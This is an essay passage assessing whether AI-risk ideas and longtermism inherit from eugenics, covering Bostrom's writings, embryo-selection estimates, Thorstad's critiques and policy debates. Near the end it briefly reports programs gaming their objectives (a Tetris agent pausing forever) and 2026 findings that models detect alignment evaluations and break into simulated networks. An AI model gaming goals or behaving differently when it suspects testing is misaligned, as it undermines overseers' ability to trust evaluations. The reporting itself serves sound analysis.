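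Bostrom contributed the concept of existential risk and much larger population estimates, including one that 10^58 simulated people could exist in the accessible universe. Torres thinks that effective altruists came across this work around the end of the 2000s, and describes longtermism as the result of a "collision" between the two. That seems about right, but only one of those two sources, Bostrom's work, came from transhumanism. Alice Crary's *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a hostile critique, also credits the term to Ord and MacAskill. Torres's later reference article, *TESCREAL*, adds nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism to eugenics as a root of the whole movement.

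The two lines have since merged. Ord writes in *The Precipice* that keeping humanity forever as it is now might squander most of its potential, which is a transhumanist idea. Torres also objects that Singer is not an innocent source, because he and Helga Kuhse argued in 1985 that it would be right to kill some severely disabled infants. Disabled people have good reason to find that view threatening, but it isn't an attempt to improve a population's heredity, and one can accept Singer's pond argument without it.

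So the second premise is true only if it means that the movements overlap, not that they all descend from transhumanism. The charge therefore depends mostly on the claim about what the movements have kept.

### Attitudes to intelligence

Gebru and Torres's best evidence concerns particular people. They cite Cremer, the former FHI scholar, who described an internal system for scoring effective altruists that deducted points from a candidate with an IQ of 100 and awarded them only for an IQ above 120. In Truthdig, Torres quotes a leaked email in which Scott Alexander, a blogger whom many rationalists and effective altruists admire, called human biodiversity "probably partially correct" and begged the recipient to tell nobody. Torres also points out that Sandberg and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu took figures on IQ, poverty and crime from *The Bell Curve*, whose co-author Charles Murray is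 notorious for his claims about race and intelligence.

Torres concedes that some effective altruists and longtermists hold no such views, but argues that influential members express or tolerate them. This complaint is fair, because a community that prizes intelligence highly and regards taboos as obstacles to clear thinking will probably attract some people who believe in racial hierarchies and be slow to expel them.

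Eugenic aims are much harder to find in what effective altruists do. One of their favourite charities, the Against Malaria Foundation, pays for bed nets that mostly protect young children in Africa. First-wave eugenicists complained that charity kept the wrong people alive, so anyone who shared their aims would regard the bed nets as a mistake.

### What Bostrom wrote about fertility and IQ

Torres's case against Bostrom himself rests on more than the 1996 email. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), a founding document of longtermism, lists "'Dysgenic' pressures" among its "crunches", his name for outcomes in which people survive but never regain or surpass their present level of technology. He writes that an advanced society may depend on having enough intellectually talented people, and that in some places intellectual achievement seems to go with having fewer children. Over a long period,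 he says, we might evolve into "a less brainy but more fertile species".

Torres's quotation in Truthdig ends there, but Bostrom's next three short paragraphs mostly withdraw the worry. He says that IQ scores had risen dramatically over the previous century, though it was unsettled whether this reflected real gains in ability. He expects genetic engineering to let parents choose genes that correlate with intelligence, health and long life. He also thinks human evolution is so slow that other developments will make the issue moot before it has any significant effect. At the end of the list, he writes that crunches overall seem much less likely than sudden disasters and should not dominate anyone's thinking.

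Leaving this out makes it look as if Bostrom feared a risk that he raised and largely dismissed. Torres also suspects that "in some places" has a racial meaning, since white people tended to have fewer children than other groups. Bostrom does not mention race in the entry, and he could just as well have meant graduates and non-graduates in the same country.

Still, the entry is not harmless. Bostrom gives no source for the correlation, which could make a population less intelligent only if genes explain part of the difference in achievement. He takes for granted that they do, which was the central assumption of the first-wave eugenicists. He also says that he ordered his lists roughly by probability, so it is odd that he put this entry above the possibility that the technology proves too difficult, when he expected the problem to become moot.

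Torres's other piece of evidence is *The Wisdom of Nature*, a chapter by Bostrom and Sandberg that first appeared in 2009, though Torres dates it to 2017. Bostrom and Sandberg ask why, if some change to the human body would be such an improvement, evolution has not already made it. One possible answer is that evolution favours whatever leaves the most descendants, while people value other things. Torres quotes their statement, in a footnote, that IQ "correlates negatively with fertility in many modern societies", but omits the next sentence, where they suggest that this may be an example of this mismatch between what evolution favours and what people value. They do not call the correlation a danger or propose to do anything about it.

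The footnote's sources are more objectionable than the footnote itself. Bostrom and Sandberg cite three papers from 1978 to 1988. According to Torres, one of these papers reported that Black Americans scored about three-quarters of a standard deviation below white Americans on vocabulary tests, and argued that earlier studies had missed the negative trend partly because they left out nonwhite people. Citing a paper for one finding does not commit Bostrom and Sandberg to the rest of it. But Bostrom had once had to apologise for a remark about race and IQ, and he could have looked for better sources or left out the footnote.

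A passage that Torres does not discuss in Truthdig comes closer to human biodiversity. Bostrom and Sandberg describe a study proposing that Ashkenazi Jews have high IQ scores partly because carrying one copy of certain disease genes might improve cognition. They say only that, if the prediction held up, it would suggest a method of enhancement. In his apology Bostrom disclaimed any particular interest in whether genes contribute to differences between groups, but the passage suggests he had at least a passing interest in 2009. The same chapter lists "lack of racial prejudice" among traits that may be good for society.

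### How much embryo selection could do

"Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement", a 2014 paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom, examines what would happen if parents using fertility treatment could choose the embryo with the best genetic prospects for intelligence. Torres cites its highest estimate, a gain of up to 130 IQ points, as evidence of an obsession with IQ.

Embryos from the same parents differ genetically, as siblings do. Suppose their genetic prospects for IQ follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The expected advantage of the best of *n* embryos over the average one is then

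expected gain = 7.5 × *E*(*n*),

where *E*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten embryos *E*(*n*) is about 1.54, and 1.54 × 7.5 gives 11.5 points.

| Embryos | Expected maximum, *E*(*n*) | Expected gain in IQ points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 |

These gains match the ones Shulman and Bostrom give. Extra embryos help less and less, and few couples undergoing treatment have even ten.

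The 7.5 is derived from the spread of IQ in the population, which has a standard deviation of 15 and therefore a variance of 225. If the genetic effects that parents pass on account for half of that variance, and the variance among siblings is half of that genetic share, the variance among embryos is 225 ÷ 4, or about 56, and its square root is 7.5. Using all of this spread is optimistic because it assumes that a test can predict an embryo's genetic prospects perfectly. With a real test, the gain has to be multiplied by the correlation between the test score and those prospects. A correlation of 0.3 would reduce the 11.5 points to about 3.5.

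Later estimates are lower. Gwern Branwen, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, used evidence that common genetic variants explain at least 33% of the variance in intelligence scores. With that figure, the same arithmetic gives a spread of about 6.1 points and an upper limit of about 9 for the best of ten. Karavani and colleagues (2019) estimated that the genetic scores actually available would give an average gain of about 2.5 points. UC Davis Letters and Science Magazine describes a 2021 study in the New England Journal of Medicine that found no statistically significant difference in expected educational attainment between embryos selected for it and embryos picked at random from the same parents. Educational attainment is not IQ, but both results suggest that selection would have gained a couple very little. Genetic scores predict poorly among siblings and almost nothing among people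 of colour.

The 130-point gain would require scientists to turn stem cells from selected embryos into eggs and sperm, create new embryos from those, and repeat the process for ten generations in the laboratory. Nobody could do this in 2014. Shulman and Bostrom gave the figure as a ceiling and warned of diminishing returns, and Torres reports it as a maximum.

### From better people to better machines

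Bostrom used the same estimates in *Superintelligence*, where he discusses genetic selection as one way to exceed present human intelligence and concludes that machines could go much further. This is probably the best support for the claim that AGI continues a eugenic project, since he treats selecting embryos and building machines as alternative ways to reach the same goal. Gebru and Torres describe AGI as the attempt to create "a superior being akin to a machine-god".

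The funding history also supports their argument, since it shows that people from these movements clearly helped to start the AGI race. Globaia recounts that the founders of DeepMind secured Thiel's investment after a Singularity Summit in 2010. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Bankman-Fried's companies supplied $500 million of the $704 million that Anthropic raised within about a year of its founding.

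But the ambition to build AGI is older than the movements. The researchers who launched the field in 1955 already wanted machines capable of "the most advanced human thought activities", and Microsoft could see a use for ChatGPT without drawing on transhumanism. Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI do not hold these views. The two projects also differ in kind. Eugenics, in either wave, is about which people are born and what they inherit, and building a machine changes nobody's heredity. If the word is stretched to cover any attempt to make something more intelligent than we are, it loses most of its force as an accusation.

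### Which eugenics the texts support

Bostrom's published work and his apology support liberal eugenics, but not coercive eugenics. The World Transhumanist Association's FAQ, most of which Bostrom wrote, condemns the coercion of the old eugenics programmes and rejects the "racialist and classist assumptions" behind them. Savulescu came closest to supporting compulsion in Bostrom's circle when, according to Torres, he argued that biological enhancement of people's morals should be mandatory.

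They do not support racial eugenics either. "Transhumanist Values" calls racism unacceptable, and neither the 2002 entry nor the 2009 chapter proposes favouring one race over another. Torres replies that such declarations are easy to make and that the community's behaviour contradicts them. Declarations cannot show how people behave, but they are good evidence of what a doctrine is, and these date from long before anybody was publicising the email. One can fairly criticise Bostrom for being careless about whom he cited.

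Torres also argues that liberal eugenics would have much the same result as the old kind, making societies more uniform and more unequal. This could happen without any law if most parents want the same traits and only some can pay for them. But it would take far better technology than the studies describe. For that reason, Emily Merchant, a historian at UC Davis, worries less about a genetic divide than about embryo screening leading people to reshape social institutions around the belief that genes determine how a life goes. That could happen even if the screening never works.

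## What these events can and cannot show about AI risk

Every criticism of Bostrom and his institute could be true whether or not advanced AI is dangerous. To get from those criticisms to a conclusion about AI risk, a critic has to argue that an idea is false because of where it came from, that a person's judgement is poor because of his character, that a community is unreliable because of its culture, or that people support certain policies because of their ideology. Some of these arguments are much better than others.

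### From origins to falsehood

The crudest argument has two premises: that the fear of AI came from transhumanists, whose movement grew partly out of eugenics, and that ideas with such an ancestry are false. The second premise is an example of the genetic fallacy, judging a claim by its origin instead of the reasons for it. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation while studying heredity, but epidemiologists are still right to use it to study racial gaps in healthcare.

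A better version of the argument is that origins matter when a belief has no other support. Suppose a man expects a horse to win because of a tip, then learns that the tipster gives every customer a different horse. The horse may still win, but he no longer has any reason to think so. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, repeats Gebru and Torres's comparison of the TESCREAL movements to Christianity, on the grounds that both rely on a choice between utopia and apocalypse. That comparison could support an argument of this kind. If people fear AI because such a story satisfies a religious need, they would fear it whether or not it was dangerous.

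These events should worry people whose belief in AI risk rests mainly on a gripping story. They do little to weaken the argument in *Superintelligence*, because readers can examine its steps, such as the claim that staying switched on helps a machine to achieve most goals, without knowing who wrote them.

Torres has a good point that a word's origins can also affect its meaning. In *AI Safety, Explained* (2026), Torres argues that Bostrom coined "existential risk" for anything that would prevent a vast posthuman future, so that never building superintelligence would count as a catastrophe. On this reading, "aligned" AI is AI that delivers that future. Bostrom's definition does include losing the potential for "desirable future development", and readers who don't share his idea of what is desirable can reject that part. But it also includes extinction, which is bad on almost any view. And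 many researchers use "alignment" to mean only getting AI systems to do what people intend.

### From character to judgement

The argument from character is legitimate because part of the case for AI risk rests on Bostrom's judgement or that of people close to him. He showed poor judgement in his apology and in running FHI, and people who judge badly in one matter are somewhat more likely to judge badly in another. How much this matters depends on which parts of the case readers can check for themselves.

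Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, rely on both kinds of claim. They describe a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing, and another trained to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level. When researchers moved the coin, the program still went to the right-hand end. Other researchers can repeat these experiments, and Bostrom's character has no effect on the results.

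The probabilities are harder to check. Shulman and Thornley start from Ord's estimate of a 10% existential risk from AI over the next century, which he gets by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI by a 20% chance that it leads to catastrophe. They combine this with his estimates of 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war:

chance of avoiding all three = 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 83%.

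Shulman and Thornley arrive at a 17% risk of global catastrophe per century, or about 1.85% per decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and the world population is below 9 billion, so the average American's risk of dying in one over the next ten years is about 1%. The arithmetic is correct, but that risk would fall to about 0.5% if Ord's figure for AI were 1% instead of 10%, and no experiment can directly determine which figure is right. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three sets they use, and admit that machine learning researchers in one survey gave implausibly different answers when the questions changed slightly.

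Donors also depend on trust when they choose which risks to fund, since few of them can compare a grant for AI research with one for vaccines. The weight an analyst gives to future people is a value judgement, and it is often hard to find in the analyst's model. Readers who find it can disagree with it, but most will trust the analyst.

Someone with dreadful views on race may still do excellent work on AI. But forecasting AI risk also means forecasting what companies and governments will do, which takes some sense of how people and institutions behave, and former colleagues thought Bostrom lacked this. Giving somewhat less weight to his own unsupported estimates seems right.

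Readers should discount other people's estimates less than Bostrom's, but still somewhat, because similar numbers from people in one circle are weaker evidence than similar numbers from people who don't know each other. Ord worked at FHI, and a much-cited 19% estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 comes from a survey that Sandberg and Bostrom ran at a conference in Oxford in 2008.

### From a community's culture to its reliability

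If many of the estimates come from one community, its habits of thought matter. David Thorstad, the former GPI philosopher, began a blog series in 2024 on human biodiversity in effective altruist and rationalist circles. Much of the series concerns Manifest, an annual conference on prediction markets.

In 2023 Manifest invited Richard Hanania, a political writer who once published racist essays under a pseudonym and has since renounced them. Thorstad recounts that the organisers turned Hanania's talk into a book signing after protests, then brought him back the next year as a special guest. Thorstad also objects to several other speakers, three of whom appeared as recently as 2026. In *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?*, an organiser explained that Hanania had supported prediction markets and that another contested guest, Jonathan Anomaly, had given an impressive talk on screening embryos.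 One commenter wanted to talk about forecasting but did not want to be associated with the event.

The fourth part of the series is about Scott Alexander. It cites the leaked email on human biodiversity, Alexander's support for a charity that pays drug users to be sterilised, and a post naming Charles Murray as welfare czar in an imaginary government. Gaensbauer (2024) linked to this part on the EA Forum, where readers argued about almost every item. One pointed out that the imaginary government was a joke, since it also put Bitcoin's unknown inventor in charge of the Treasury. Nick Laing thought Thorstad had unfairly maligned the charity, whose founder had adopted the children of addicts. Kaspar Brandner complained that Thorstad never showed Alexander's claims to be false.

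These replies weaken some of the evidence, but they don't overturn Thorstad's overall account of Alexander. Thorstad could not confirm that the email was genuine, and Alexander declined to comment when asked about it. David Mathers, who has read Alexander for years and used to admire him, said that Alexander's review of a book by Hanania openly gave some human biodiversity views "moderate probability". Brandner's complaint also overlooks Thorstad's purpose, which was to establish what an influential writer believes and how his community responds.

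To extend this criticism to work on AI risk, a critic must add that people who tolerate race science reason badly in general. The best support for this comes from another commenter, Matrice Jacobine, who quoted a far-right reader of Alexander's old blog explaining that arguments about IQ were "entry points" for recruiting people to white nationalism. Rationalists take pride in judging a claim separately from the motives of whoever makes it. This is a fault in their method, because people who do it on principle are easy to manipulate.

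The community's taste for unpopular views is still a weak guide to whether it is wrong about AI. One reader who mostly agreed with Thorstad about Alexander continued to value what Alexander wrote about antidepressants. That taste could also lead people to worry about AI either too much or too little. Brian Chau, whose talk at Manifest in 2024 is on Thorstad's list, ran a lobby group that opposed AI safety regulation.

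### Thorstad's criticism on the merits

Thorstad's academic papers don't rely on these events or on anything effective altruists have said about IQ, and they weaken Bostrom's arguments far more than the email does.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, begins with a calculation that Bostrom published in 2013. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, about 10^16 lives lie ahead. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8, is then worth a hundred million lives. Thorstad replies that this is a cut in the risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a 10^-8 chance of surviving those ten million centuries, the risk in each century must be below about two in a million. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20%. The reduction would therefore mean making every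 century roughly 100,000 times safer, which nobody today knows how to do.

In *High risk, low reward* he shows that a high estimate of risk does not make reducing it more valuable. Suppose every century is worth *v* and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. Getting through this century is then worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and the later ones that people can expect to reach. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of getting through by *f* × *r*, so

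gain = (*f* × *r*) × (*v*/*r*) = *f* × *v*.

Removing a tenth of this century's risk gains a tenth of a century's value whether the risk is 20% or 0.1% per century. A higher risk makes the reduction larger, but this is offset because the future is also likely to be shorter.

Longtermists usually answer that the danger is temporary. With a risk of 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, humanity could expect another 1,000 centuries if it survived this one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then add 20 centuries to the expected future, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk never fell. Thorstad thinks longtermists have given little reason to expect such a fall.

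Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, replies that they don't need much reason. If there is a 10% chance that near-perfect safety is possible and a 10% chance that humanity lasts long enough to reach it, the value of reducing risk falls by a factor of 100, which hardly matters if the future could hold 10^52 people. The reply works if one accepts multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous values. But as a commenter there observed, the argument now also has to assume that a dangerous technology could remove all other dangers, which many people, including donors, will find much less attractive. It also depends on probabilities that nobody can check, and readers depend most on trust when they can't check a claim.

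In other papers Thorstad questions how likely catastrophe is. He argues that the case for rapidly self-improving AI rests on weak assumptions about growth, and that theorems about machines seeking power prove less than people think. The pace of AI research bears on the first of these claims far more than Bostrom's 1996 email does. Thorstad allows that reducing existential risk may be well worth doing even if he is right about the value of the far future.

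### From ideology to policy

Gebru, Torres and other critics also use the eugenics charge in arguments about policy. They say that people with TESCREAL beliefs shape AI-risk policy, and that these beliefs divert limited attention and money from people whom AI already harms to an imagined future. They conclude that such policy harms marginalised people and suits AI companies, because the companies would rather discuss a future superintelligence than their present conduct.

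At the RightsCon conference in June 2023, Gebru questioned how much attention existential worries deserve, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). That December, *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) listed a range of such criticisms from AI ethics researchers. Some traced all concern about alignment to eugenics. Others thought that elites worry about extinction because it is the only harm from AI likely to reach them. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) described the wish to replace people with digital minds as "digital eugenics". Torres also quoted the technology pioneer Jaron Lanier as saying that he often meets AI workers who think it would be good to wipe people out.

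In November 2026, *Whose Safety?* applied the framing to company safety policies, which typically require action once a model reaches some dangerous capability. According to the paper, harms to Black people are "architecturally absent" from this logic and so never oblige a company to act. This is the most useful form of the criticism, and it doesn't need the eugenics premise. Anyone can check the policies for the omission, which would matter just as much if the policies had no intellectual connection to eugenics.

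The claim about distraction is partly testable. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran survey experiments with 10,800 people and found that warnings of catastrophe did not make them less concerned about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Emma Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". She is no advocate of the existential risk view, since she called it "sci-fi doom" when announcing the result. The experiments measured what the public worries about, and a regulator with a fixed budget may still have to choose which risks to address. The post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* therefore goes too far in concluding from them that the charge of distraction is untrue.

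In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published on openparliament.ca, AI safety researcher David Krueger called the idea that extinction risk is a "corporate PR stunt" "demonstrably false", because the concerns go back decades, to long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. The companies therefore did not invent the fear, but they could still exploit it, and Krueger allows that their chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype a product.

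### AI risk without Bostrom or longtermism

People worried about AI risk before Bostrom was born. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, and in 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want. Bostrom developed the argument and made it famous, but it does not depend on him.

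The case for reducing AI risk doesn't depend on longtermism. Shulman and Thornley make it with the cost-benefit analysis that governments already use for roads and medicines. If a programme lowered every American's risk of death by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save about 330,000 lives in expectation. At $10 million a life, roughly what US agencies assume, that would be worth $3.3 trillion even if future generations counted for nothing. This argument avoids a moral premise that many people reject, but it still depends on estimates of the risk and on whether the programme would work. Shulman also worked with Bostrom for years, so the analysis is not independent of Bostrom's circle.

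Dan Hendrycks is a clearer example of why rejecting longtermism does not commit anyone to thinking that AI is safe. He runs the Center for AI Safety, which, according to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*, published the 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) attacks utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing. He fears that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. A commenter on *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* objected that he assumes utilitarianism is wrong because he dislikes its conclusions. Hendrycks shares Torres's suspicion of the ideology and Bostrom's fear of the technology. Torres, too, wants AI development halted.

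By 2026, professional testers of AI systems had also produced evidence about AI risk. In February, the second International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The institute also found that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, although the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models some extra access.

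This evidence supports two steps of the argument for AI risk that once rested mostly on reasoning: that AI systems can become very capable at dangerous tasks, and that good behaviour in a test may not predict behaviour outside it. Bostrom's reputation has no bearing on either finding, and they do not show that a model wants to harm anyone.

### Surveys and governments

Surveys show that effective altruism lost trust, but not how much of the loss was due to the email. In December 2022 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement, asked effective altruists about the collapse of FTX. More than 30% said they had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders. This survey took place a month before Bostrom's apology for the email, so anyone using later surveys has to separate the effect of the racist email from that of the FTX fraud.

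Politicians still seem interested in AI risk. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, by early December 2026 members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, though none was law. In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

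The idea's standing has risen remarkably since Bostrom was discussing it with a few colleagues twenty years ago. That rise is poor evidence that the idea is sound, because governments can adopt bad theories as readily as good ones, as California did when its legislators thought eugenics respectable enough to write into law.
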